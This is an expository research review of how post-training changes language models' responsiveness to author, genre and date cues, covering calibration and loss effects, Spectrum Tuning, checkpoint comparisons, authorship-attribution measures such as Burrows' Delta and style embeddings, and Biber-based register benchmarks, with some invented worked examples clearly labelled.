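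The capability tasks are standard tests with right answers, such as science questions and reading comprehension. They use the same format and the same kind of examples. The tuned models did as well on these as the base models or better, so they hadn't become generally bad at using examples. Two of the seven gains on the suite itself came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what models learn in post-training.

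Most of the suite concerns people's preferences and opinions, and no task is devoted to bylines or publication dates. The tasks closest to genre cues use haiku, quiz-show questions and Reddit posts. In the task closest to an author cue, the model is given a UK resident's written opinions on some political questions and predicts what that person wrote on another. After tuning, the loss on these texts rose from 164 to 203 for Gemma, from 168 to 210 for Qwen and from 167 to 176 for Llama. But the text to predict contains the person's view and a rating of how strongly they agree, as well as their writing style, so the rise can't be attributed to style alone.

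### Overconfidence also raises the loss

The loss is very high when a model is confident in a wrong answer, because the right answer then has a low probability. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.2 (in natural logarithms), and at a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. If tuning makes a model put nearly all its probability on its top answer, the loss can rise steeply even though that answer is right about as often as before.

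This evidently happened to Gemma on the World Values Survey. Tuning raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10, but its accuracy only fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. Its *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points.

The same pattern appears across the five fixed-answer tasks for which Sorensen and colleagues tabulate full results. Averaged over the three pairs, accuracy was 42.6% before tuning and 42.7% after, while average loss rose from 1.58 to 3.73. Nearly all of that rise came from Gemma and Qwen, whose calibration got much worse. Llama's calibration improved on four of the five tasks, and its average loss rose only from 1.64 to 1.69.

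Overconfidence also complicates Sorensen and colleagues' test of cues that consist only of a description, such as "Democrat" or the name of a country. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities and the answers of real respondents. The tuned model was further from the real answers in 20 of 21 comparisons. For example, on a question about how likely people of a given party were to read a certain book, Gemma's divergence rose from 0.063 to 0.328. The researchers attribute this clear loss of fidelity largely to the tuned models' narrow distributions. But the higher divergence is little evidence of lost sensitivity to the cues, because a model's most probable answer could change with the party, as it should, while its probabilities remained far from the spread of answers that either party gives.

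The accuracy counts for the whole suite are better evidence of lost steerability because they depend only on which answer the model ranks first. They still favour the base models by 35 to 7. But a change in a model's default answer can also lower accuracy, and Sorensen and colleagues say one possible explanation for their results is strong defaults that examples can't easily override.

#### Comparing right and wrong cues

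A tester can separate overconfidence from a failure to use the cue by computing each model's likelihood gain, which is the loss under a wrong cue minus the loss under the right one. Suppose writers chose "upon" over "on" 60% of the time in 1913 and 40% of the time in 1950. The text comes from 1913, and the three models below are invented. Each loss is an average per choice between the two words.

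| Model | Probability of "upon", 1913 heading | Probability of "upon", 1950 heading | Loss, right heading | Loss, wrong heading | Gain from right heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Tuned A, overconfident | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Tuned B, ignores the heading | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Under the right heading alone, A and B look equally damaged. The wrong heading shows that A responds to the date and B doesn't.

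A model's gain can also grow because its probabilities become more extreme. A's gain is more than five times the base model's, but its probabilities contain no more information about 1913. They are the base model's probabilities pushed towards 0 and 1, with every log-odds multiplied by about 5.4. The difference in log-odds between two cues grows by the same factor, although it stays the same when tuning only moves the default. Before comparing gains across models, testers should recalibrate each model by dividing its log-odds by a single constant, chosen to minimise the loss on a separate set of real texts. For a full vocabulary, this amounts to choosing a temperature. Recalibration turns A back into the base model and leaves B's gain at zero. One constant won't correct everything in real models, so it makes sense to report the gain both before and after recalibration.

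A similar control would work for Spectrum Suite, where the published scores all come from matching descriptions and examples. A tester could keep a respondent's next answer but replace the earlier answers with someone else's. If the loss hardly changes, the model isn't using what it has seen of the person. Plotting the loss against k would also help, because a model with a poor default that it corrects quickly can have the same average loss as one with a good default that it never revises.

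### An earlier result that doesn't depend on confidence

Li and colleagues found the same problem in 2024. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, on nine collections of text. Performance declined after RLHF even on chat conversations, which resemble the data used to tune the models.

Overconfidence was an obvious possible explanation. When the RLHF models continued their own text, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. So Li and colleagues added the Shannon Game, a test that counts how many wrong words a model ranks above the right one. Making a model more confident without changing its ranking doesn't change that count. They ran the test on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the task is to predict the last word.

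| Llama 2 model | Wrong guesses before the right word, base | Wrong guesses, after RLHF | Exact matches, base | Exact matches, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.62 | 9.99 | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 70B | 6.18 | 8.64 | 67.6% | 66.5% |

The order of the predicted words had also changed, so overconfidence can't explain the whole decline. In the larger model, the first guess was right almost as often as before, but when it was wrong, the right word tended to be further down the list. The comparison used one dataset and one family of models, and it didn't vary any cues. RLHF may have moved the model's default predictions towards the vocabulary of chat or weakened the influence of the passage, and the ranks don't distinguish between these explanations.

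Li and colleagues think some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. A model benefits from keeping its own next sentences predictable when it writes a long, coherent answer, but to predict other people's documents it must preserve all the uncertainty in them. In support, they show that 100 responses by an RLHF model to one prompt often share long identical passages in the same order. Their base models did not show this pattern, even with sampling settings that made the two sets of responses about equally varied in their short word sequences. Their argument that better training methods can't avoid the trade-off is more speculative.

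### How much further training can recover

RLHF may leave the ability to predict arbitrary text intact but unused. Li and colleagues trained the RLHF models further on the documents, but this didn't close the gap with the base models, so they cautiously concluded that recovering the ability is at least not trivial.

Spectrum Tuning, the training method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, gives a more encouraging result. It works as follows:

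1. Choose a task, take its description and a set of examples, and shuffle the examples.
2. Join them into one sequence with the description first. In a fifth of sequences, leave the description out.
3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it, and compute the loss on the outputs only. If the description is missing, skip the first output too, since nothing in the context helps to predict it.
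4. Adjust the model to reduce this loss. Go through the data just once, because repeated passes would teach it the particular samples instead of the distribution they came from.

The first output can be anything that fits the description, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all valid outputs in the right proportions. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting those proportions to fit the examples so far. Shuffling the examples teaches the model that their order doesn't matter.

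When applied to base models, this training produced models that roughly matched the originals on tasks from data sources they hadn't trained on. On tasks with fixed answers, the tuned models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other, but their accuracy was better in 3, worse in 2 and the same in 10. On free-text tasks, they did better in 4 comparisons, worse in 1 and the same in 28. Some of the improvement in loss probably came from learning the layout and the permitted answers, since training on ordinary capability questions in the same format cut the fixed-answer loss almost as much.

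Those models had never been trained as assistants, so that experiment shows how to avoid the damage. A variant started from the instruction-tuned models instead, to test whether the damage can be reversed. In this table, the loss of the standard Spectrum-tuned models is set to 1.

| Model | Relative loss, fixed answers | Relative loss, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.62 | 1.30 |
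| Instruction-tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.05 |

A single pass through fewer than 39,000 sequences therefore removed most of the excess loss. For fixed answers, better calibration could account for much of the recovery. On free text a small gap remained, which agrees with the direction of Li and colleagues' result but suggests that most of the ability could be recovered with little training. Sorensen and colleagues don't report how well these retrained models work as assistants. The standard Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 5.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, compared with 53.8 for the ordinary tuned version.

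### Which stage of post-training is responsible

A tuned model has usually been through several stages of training, and comparing it only with the base model does not show which stages mattered. Sorensen and colleagues leave this question for later work, and their models had at most 14 billion parameters. A few developers release a copy of the model, or *checkpoint*, after each stage, which allows finer comparisons. OLMo 2 7B has four checkpoints: the base model, then one each after instruction tuning, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

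*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well these checkpoints recalled information given earlier in the context. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after instruction tuning, then only to 49 and 48 after the other two stages. This suggests, as the capability results did, that tuning can make a model much better at using its context when there is a right answer. But in a separate run that trained an OLMo 3 model on code with reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning first, one measure of recall fell from 0.59 to 0.51 over 2,400 steps. Comparing released checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the data also change from stage to stage. In controlled experiments, which can isolate that effect, Dierking and colleagues found that instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO could each reduce steerability when the training favoured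 one point of view.

Several other studies from 2026 follow models through the stages of training. They measure how varied the outputs are rather than how the models respond to a cue, but their designs are still useful for testing cues. One difficulty is that the prompt format tends to change when tuning begins. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) gives raw text to the base version of OLMo 2 and uses the chat template for the later checkpoints, so any difference between the base model and the first tuned checkpoint could come from the tuning or the format. Comparisons between later checkpoints don't have this problem.

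Base models also need help to produce usable answers. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests of generation, fewer than 20% of base model outputs were valid when the models were given only a description, compared with over 70% for tuned models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives the base model three worked examples, keeping their lists and bold type in one condition and removing them in another. Comparing the two conditions shows how much of a difference in the output comes from formatting the model picked up from the examples. For a test of genre or period, the examples would have to contain no hint of either.

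Comparing checkpoints in the OLMo 3 family can further separate the effects of training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 of them, all descended from one base model. Six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so they show what that stage does without instruction tuning or DPO. In the conversational branch, instruction tuning started from a checkpoint already instruction-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, so subtracting the base model's score gives the combined effect of two rounds. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO. If scores dropped after DPO in both Apertus and OLMo, DPO's position in the sequence would be a less likely explanation.

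A test of bylines or dates could give all these checkpoints correct and incorrect headings, with and without the chat template. If the recalibrated gain fell sharply after instruction tuning and then stayed level, and the fall also appeared without the template, instruction tuning would be the likely cause. If the fall appeared only with the template, the chat markup would be outweighing a heading that the model can still use.

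## Testing author cues

An author cue can be a name, such as "William Wordsworth", or a few samples of someone's writing. A researcher tests the cue by giving it to the model, asking for a new text on a set topic, and measuring how closely the result resembles the author's work. In most published tests, tuned models imitate authors poorly, and some apparent successes come from the topic or from copied sentences.

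### Choosing authors, cues and topics

A tester can cue a famous author by name alone, but the model may have memorised some of that author's work. Ordinary people have to be cued with samples of their writing, which the model is less likely to have memorised, although public archives of emails and blog posts may also be in its training data.

Researchers commonly hold the topic fixed in one of two ways. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 summarise a real text by each author, then asked other models to write a text from the summary in that author's style. Every imitation therefore has a genuine counterpart with the same content, but the prompt contains the author's favourite subjects. Gupta and Ishihara instead named a product category that the samples didn't cover, so no genuine review has the same content as the imitation.

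A handful of samples seems to be enough. Wang, Tripto and colleagues found little difference across two to ten samples, and *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tried up to 20 excerpts per author, got the best results with five. The choice of samples matters more. When Wang, Tripto and colleagues picked samples on the same subject as the target text, a classifier recognised the intended author much less often. For emails, the rate fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that samples on one subject show too little of the author's range.

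### Attribution, verification and distance

*Attribution* means deciding which of several candidate authors wrote a text. *Verification* means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Both can use a measure of *distance* between texts. Attribution picks the nearest candidate, and verification checks whether the distance is below a threshold.

One of the simplest distances is *Burrows' Delta*, which John Burrows proposed in 2002. It uses the most frequent words in a language, such as "the" and "but", because authors use them at different rates whatever the subject. The calculation has three steps:

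1. Count how often each word occurs per 1,000 words in every text.
2. Subtract the word's average rate in a reference collection and divide by its standard deviation there. The result is a *z-score*. Without this step, "the" would swamp the rarer words.
3. For two texts, take the difference between their z-scores for each word, ignore the sign, and average over the words.

As a formula, with n words and z for the z-scores:

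Δ(text, author) = (1/n) × Σ |z(text) − z(author)|

This invented example uses three words, though real applications use a hundred or more. Each cell gives the rate per 1,000 words, with the z-score in brackets.

| | "the" | "but" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the reference collection | 60 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Author A | 52 (−1) | 7 (+1) | 2.5 (+2) |
| Author B | 64 (+0.5) | 4 (−0.5) | 1 (−1) |
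| Another genuine text by A | 56 (−0.5) | 7 (+1) | 2 (+1) |
| A model's imitation of A | 68 (+1) | 6 (+0.5) | 3 (+3) |

The imitation's distance from A is (2 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 1.17, and its distance from B is (0.5 + 1 + 4) / 3, or 1.83. Attribution therefore picks A, and the imitation appears successful. But A's other genuine text is only 0.5 from A, so a verification threshold such as 0.8 would accept that text and reject the imitation. The attribution to A also depends on "very", which the model overuses. Without that word, the distances would be 1.25 from A and 0.75 from B, and attribution would pick B.

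Delta is less reliable on short texts. One extra "very" in a 700-word review raises the word's rate by 1.4 per 1,000 words, which is nearly three standard deviations in this example. Topic and content also easily confound distances of this kind, as Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) warn in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*.

Many recent studies instead use a *style embedding*, the kind of network described earlier that gives texts by the same person similar lists of numbers. They usually compare two lists by *cosine distance*, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

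Embeddings designed to capture meaning are poor at distinguishing authors. Liu and colleagues tested four of them on passages from novels on the same subject. The average similarity of two passages by the same author was only 0.05 to 0.07 higher than that of passages by different authors. Further training on pairs labelled by authorship widened the gap to between 0.25 and 0.41. However, the network can also learn subject matter from these labels. If one author in the training data always writes about sailing, the network can learn to identify that author by mentions of ships.

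### Why news reporters look easy to imitate

Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested how well six models could imitate the writing of 400 people, using news articles, emails from the energy company Enron, Reddit posts and blogs. They gave each model a summary of a real text and five random samples of its author's writing. Four of the models also did the task with the summary alone. The researchers counted an imitation as a success if classifiers trained on the authors' real texts ranked the right author among the five most likely.

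This table gives the results for GPT-4o, in per cent. The guessing rates are five divided by the number of authors.

| | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 50 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, no samples | 83.9 | 28.6 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o, five samples | 86.6 | 59.7 | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| Authors' real texts | 94.9 | 79.8 | 89.7 | 95.5 |

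GPT-4o appears to be very good at imitating reporters, but it scored nearly as well when it had no information about how they write. The samples added less than 3 points for news, compared with 31 for emails, 22 for blogs and 8 for Reddit. Its sensitivity to the samples was thus lowest for the genre in which its score was highest. (Other models gained more from the news samples. Gemma 3 27B rose from 86.3% to 93.3%, close to the score for real articles.)

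Wang, Tripto and colleagues think the high scores without samples are mostly due to topic. Their classifiers use content as well as style, and reporters tend to cover different subjects. If only one of the 50 reporters writes about a certain airline, a summary that mentions the airline reveals the author, no matter how the model phrases the article.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the same news collection as controlled for topic, because its reporters often write about the same companies and events. But the paper's results suggest that content helps a great deal in identifying the reporter. Two embeddings designed to ignore content identified the right reporter for only 4% and 8% of articles, where guessing would get 2%. Methods that could also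 use content got between 66% and 80%. The reporters may all cover business, but each may still write regularly about particular companies. However, the best of those methods suppressed the strongest signals of content and did better than the same model without that step, so style must carry some information too.

The verification results have a similar problem. A verifier compared each imitation with the real text whose summary the model was given. It classified 93% of GPT-4o's news articles as being by the same author, even when the model was given no samples of the author's writing. The shared content may have been enough to produce this result. "Same author" was also the desired answer in every comparison, so a verifier biased toward that answer would have scored well. To check for this, a tester should also compare each imitation with a text by someone else on the same subject.

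Swapping the samples would test more directly whether style or topic is responsible. The model would receive a summary of an article by reporter A, but samples by reporter B. If the classifier attributes the result to B, the model has picked up B's style. If it still chooses A, the attribution is due to the topic.

### When imitation is mostly copying

Gupta and Ishihara avoided much of the topic problem by asking for reviews in new product categories. For each of their 100 Amazon reviewers, they divided six genuine reviews into two groups of three. They gave each model one group at a time and had it write a review under each of two prompts, which produced 400 reviews per model and 2,400 in all.

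Distance was measured with a version of LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), the best of six embeddings tested on real reviews. It placed two reviews by the same author closer together than two reviews by different authors about 96% of the time. A distance of 0.265 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs, so an imitation counted as successful if it was closer than that to its samples.

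| Model | Average distance from samples | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.458 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

(The paper gives 0.435 for GPT-5.2 Pro and ranks it third. But its averages for the two prompts, 0.466 and 0.451, imply 0.458, which puts it fourth.)

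Reviews by different people were 0.371 apart on average, so five of the six models were no closer to their targets than a different reviewer would typically be. The targets were unusually consistent reviewers, and every comparison between two of their genuine reviews would have passed. The tests took place in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better.

Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. On average, each of its reviews repeated between three and four sentences from the samples word for word. To catch looser copying, Gupta and Ishihara also compared *trigrams*, runs of three words, using the *Jaccard score*, which is the number of trigrams two sentences share divided by the number of distinct trigrams across both.

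One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven trigrams and the second has eight. They share five, from "to implement it" to "the hard part". An exact-match search would miss this pair, but its score is 5 / (7 + 8 − 5), or 0.5.

For each person, the researchers took the highest score between any two sentences, then averaged these scores across people. Gemini averaged 0.92 with the simple prompt and 0.90 with the detailed one, which told it not to copy. Comparing the reviewers' own texts with one another gave an average of 0.33.

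The other models copied too little. People repeat favourite phrases in reviews of quite different products, but most models reused less of the samples' wording than the reviewers reused of their own. GPT-5.2 repeated only two or three sentences exactly under each prompt. A copying check should therefore look for too little overlap as well as too much. Deleting the copied sentences and measuring the distance again also shows how much resemblance remains without them.

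Models imitated a reviewer more closely when that reviewer's own texts were similar to one another, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. Having an unusual style made no consistent difference. The correlation may come partly from the measure itself, because if someone's reviews differ widely, even another genuine one will be far from most of them. Dividing each distance by the average distance among the author's own texts would allow a fairer comparison.

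Each model also kept a style of its own. A classifier that used only word frequencies could tell which of the six models had written a review, or whether a person had, with 87% accuracy. That suggests strong defaults, but the samples may still have had an effect. To test for one, a tester would need a second classifier to guess which reviewer the model was imitating. Some of the 87% may also come from typography. The list of most informative words includes "don't", "I've" and "you're" twice each, probably because some texts used straight apostrophes and others curly ones. Testers should standardise such characters first.

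### Famous authors cued by name

*Decoding AI Authorship* tested prompts that gave only an author's name and a topic, with no samples of the author's writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 300 poems in the style of Walt Whitman and 300 in the style of William Wordsworth, as well as 3,000 tweets in the style of Donald Trump and 3,000 in the style of Barack Obama. The temperature was 1.

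For each author and model, the study trained classifiers to separate the imitations from the real texts. A neural classifier's reported accuracy ranged from 90.2% to 97.4%, although the detailed figures for the lowest score work out to about 85% rather than 90.2%. A simpler classifier, using only eight measures of readability, tone and predictability, was 84.2% to 96.2% accurate.

The most useful of these measures was usually perplexity under GPT-2, a small, old language model. Most imitations were easier to predict than the real texts. Obama's tweets had a median perplexity of 64, while the models' medians for tweets in his style ranged from 18 to 28. But Claude's poems were about as hard to predict as Whitman's and Wordsworth's, and the classifiers still identified them easily.

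The imitations also used a less varied vocabulary. Trump's 3,000 tweets contained roughly 5,100 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations, at about the same total length, contained roughly 630. (These counts are the published ratios of different words to total words, multiplied by the total word counts.) Part of the gap may be because the models' tweets were all about economics or healthcare.

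These classifiers only had to distinguish human writing from a model's. An imitation might capture much of Wordsworth and still be detected because of one habit of GPT-4o's, so high accuracy doesn't show that the name had no effect. The study also never left the name out, so it can't measure how far the name moved each model's writing from its default.

However, its results allow a comparison between two names, because both sets of imitation tweets covered the same policy areas. This table gives the median score for emotional tone, where higher is more positive.

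| | Trump | Obama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tweets | 20.2 | 20.2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 96.7 | 20.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.5 | 78.4 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 88.7 | 85.5 |

The medians for the real tweets are identical, probably because many contain no emotional words and the software gives all of those the same score. Individual tweets varied widely. Even so, Gemini was clearly very sensitive to the name. Its text for Trump was far more negative than the median real tweet and its text for Obama far more positive, which is the kind of caricature described earlier.

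### Prompting compared with training on an author's work

Fine-tuning a model on one author's writing changes its weights, so the model no longer relies only on the context for information about the style. Wang, Lau and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting for 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They used each method to generate passages with given content in a given author's style. They then used six classifiers to try to identify the author and two language models to judge whether the passage kept to the content. They also measured overlap with the author's training texts using *BLEU*, a score based on shared sequences of up to four words.

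| Method | Recognised as the author | Kept to the content | Overlap with training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| StyleTunedLM, direct fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Both fine-tuned systems did far better than GPT-4 on style but were worse at following the content. Direct fine-tuning also reproduced much more of the author's wording.

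EDITORS, the researchers' own method, is designed to reduce copying by separating style from content. It first rewrites the author's passages as plain statements and trains a small set of extra weights on them. It uses these weights to find the patterns of activity inside the network most closely tied to content, then suppresses those patterns while training a second set of weights on the original passages.

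When the researchers started the second stage from weights already trained on the originals, overlap rose from 27.4 to 45.6. The style score was 54.1, almost the same as before, so the extra copying evidently didn't improve it.

A style score of 55 for fine-tuning is not far below what genuine text would probably get, since the six classifiers averaged about 62% accuracy on real passages by these authors. Four of the classifiers used the EDITORS method, which might have favoured it, but the other two ranked the systems in the same order. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4 received the prompts while EDITORS trained Llama 3.1 8B, so the gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

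Two related papers used GPT-4o for both prompting and fine-tuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) prompted GPT-4o and two other models to imitate 50 authors, then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the work of each of 30 living authors. Each training example paired an excerpt with a description of its content. On average, fine-tuning took 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), experts rated imitations for writing quality and for fidelity to the author's style. The correlation between the two scores was 0.64 for prompted imitations and 0.39 for fine-tuned ones. Among college-educated general readers, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.45, a smaller drop. The study suggests that clichés and overwritten prose in the prompted texts lowered both of the experts' scores. Low fidelity ratings from human judges may therefore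 partly reflect a dislike of a prompted model's prose.

Another option is to reward the model for sounding like the author. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. Its average style score was 0.893 out of 1, but the judge that gave this score also supplied the training reward, so the model may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. A score from a separate style measure would be better evidence.

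The form of the cue may also explain poor results from prompting. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, trained a system to turn a text's style embedding into written instructions, such as "Use short, punchy words". With human-written targets, a model that followed these instructions came 26% closer to the target style than one that received the target text itself. The method may have had an advantage because the researchers also used embeddings to measure success. Still, a model that fails to imitate samples may do better when the same style is described in words.

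### Is tuning the cause?

A tuned model may imitate a person's style poorly for reasons other than tuning. For example, three reviews may contain too little information about the style for any model to reproduce it. Showing that tuning weakened the imitation therefore requires a comparison with the base model, but Wang, Tripto and colleagues, Gupta and Ishihara and *Decoding AI Authorship* tested tuned models without their base models. *Decoding AI Authorship* attributes the upbeat tone of its imitations to RLHF, but without a base model, we can't know whether the tone was there before. The RLHF explanation also doesn't fit Gemini's imitations of Trump's tweets, which were unusually negative.

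The success of fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either. It shows that an instruction-tuned model can learn an author's style from a large body of work, but the base model might have learned it just as well, or been able to imitate the author from a few samples with no extra training.

The comparison is feasible for some of the models that Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested, including Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, because their developers have also released the base versions. A tester could compare right and wrong cues as in the previous section, measuring how well the base and tuned versions each predict a real text by author A after five samples by A, then after five by author B on similar subjects.

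The base and tuned models should also generate texts from the same samples, because a strong default style can spoil the tuned model's imitations even if its recalibrated likelihood gain matches the base model's. If the base model's texts differ from the author's writing as much as the tuned model's do, tuning is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor imitation.

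## Testing genre cues

Two studies have compared how base and tuned versions of the same models respond to genre, a comparison that is mostly missing for authors. Each study gave both versions the same passages from many genres and measured what they wrote next. In both studies, the base models stayed closer to human writing, although the tuned models had also received an instruction.

A genre cue can be a *label*, which names the genre ("Write a news report"), or a *sample*, a passage that implies the genre without naming it. Models can fail with each for different reasons. A model may continue a sample well just by keeping up its sentence patterns, but with a label it has to supply the patterns itself from what it learned in training.

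### Biber's dimensions

A news report and a private letter differ in dozens of small ways. Linguists call the variety of language used in a particular situation or genre a *register*. The standard way to measure it is *multidimensional analysis*, which Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. Biber used a program to count 67 lexical and grammatical features in each text, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and passives. He then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find features whose rates rise and fall together. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many verbs like "think" and few nouns.

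He found six main groups, or *dimensions*. The features in this table come from his results as reprinted by Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | High: contractions, "I", "you". Low: nouns, long words |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | High: past tense, "he", "she" |
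| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | High: relative clauses, nominalisations. Low: "here", "yesterday" |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | High: infinitives, "will", "must", "if" |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | High: passives, linking words like "however" |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated | High: "that" clauses, "this", "those" |

(*Nominalisations* are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development".)

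To score a text, the program turns each rate into a z-score, as in Burrows' Delta. It then adds the z-scores of the features at the high end and subtracts those at the low end. Suppose a letter has z-scores of 2 for contractions, 1 for verbs like "think", −1 for nouns and −0.5 for word length. On these four features, it scores 2 + 1 − (−1) − (−0.5) = 4.5, which is on the involved side. The full first dimension has 28 features, and some versions weight them by how closely each correlates with the group.

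The result is easier to interpret than a style embedding. A tester can report that a model's letters are too informational, then look up which features made them so.

### Scoring a continuation against the real one

Milička and colleagues built their benchmark on these dimensions. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, describe the texts behind it. The English source is BE21, a collection of 500 samples of recent British writing in many genres. The test has five steps:

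1. Split each sample after the first 500 words, leaving about 1,500 words of real continuation.
2. Give the model the first part and have it continue.
3. Score the first part, the real second part and the model's continuation on all six dimensions.
4. For each dimension, subtract the continuation's score from the real second part's score, and average over all the texts.
5. Divide by the standard error of the average difference between the two human parts, which comes from resampling the texts.

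People's style also varies within a text, so the last step measures that variation as a baseline. On the first dimension, the second parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts.

This invented example uses the first dimension and five texts.

| Text | First part | Real second part | Model's continuation | Real minus model | Second part minus first |
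|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 | −4 |
| Romance | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Detective story | 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| News report | −12 | −13 | −13 | 0 | −1 |
| Research article | −16 | −18 | −18 | 0 | −2 |
| **Average** | 1.4 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 4 | −1 |

The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of 2.24. Dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 1, so the model's score is 4 / 1, or 4. Milička and colleagues calculate an overall figure by squaring the scores on the six dimensions, adding them and taking the square root.

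The score depends on the number of texts as well as the size of the shift. With 500 texts that varied as much as these five, the standard error would be 0.1 and the same four-point shift would score 40. A high score can therefore mean a moderate change in style measured very precisely, so it's better to report the shift in points as well.

The average also can't show whether a model responds to genre. A model that ignored every cue and wrote every continuation at 0.4, the average of the real second parts, would still get a perfect score of 0 in this example.

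A tester can measure sensitivity by plotting each continuation's score against the score of the passage that prompted it and fitting a line. In the example, the slope is 0.98 for the real second parts and 0.74 for the model's continuations, so the model preserves about three quarters of the difference between passages. The model that ignores genre would have a slope of 0. Milička and colleagues publish plots of individual texts, which can reveal such failures even when the averages don't.

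### Base and tuned models in the benchmark

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human text in English. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the third dimension, where most others did badly. It shifted significantly on the first, second and fourth dimensions, but by about the same amount in all genres.

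On some texts, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 showed almost no sensitivity to genre. Its continuations of these texts clustered around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth regardless of the passage, which makes them extremely informational and rather persuasive.

Most models wrote more informational and less abstract prose than people did, and they shifted towards explicit reference. Milička and colleagues list the two ends of this third dimension in the opposite order from Biber's results, so the direction of that last shift needs checking against their data. Narrative style was fairly easy for the models to match.

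#### Which genres moved

Results should be broken down by genre. For example, Milička and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3.5 that completes raw text with the chat version. On the first two dimensions, the chat version shifted mainly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, while press and academic texts changed little. An average over all genres would have made this look like a moderate change everywhere.

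The benchmark uses the raw-text version as the base model in this comparison, but that version is itself instruction-tuned, as both papers acknowledge, so the result doesn't show what tuning did to fiction. It may reflect the chat layout, the added instruction or differences in how OpenAI trained the two versions.

The raw-text version received only the passage, with no chat markup or request. At temperature 1, it matched human style very well despite its tuning, so tuning doesn't always prevent a model from following a sample.

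#### The instruction and the system prompt

The researchers had asked the other tuned models to continue the passage in the same style, so that the models wouldn't treat it as a task. They also asked for at least five thousand words and said the text didn't have to be factually correct. Asking for that much text could itself affect the style, for instance by encouraging padding, which is another reason not to attribute the whole difference between base and tuned models to tuning.

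In a further experiment, the researchers kept the same model, GPT-3.5, but replaced their short request with the long, leaked system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. The model's style changed a lot, and by a fairly similar amount in every genre. In English, the result was closer to GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5 with the short request, and it ranked near the bottom of the benchmark.

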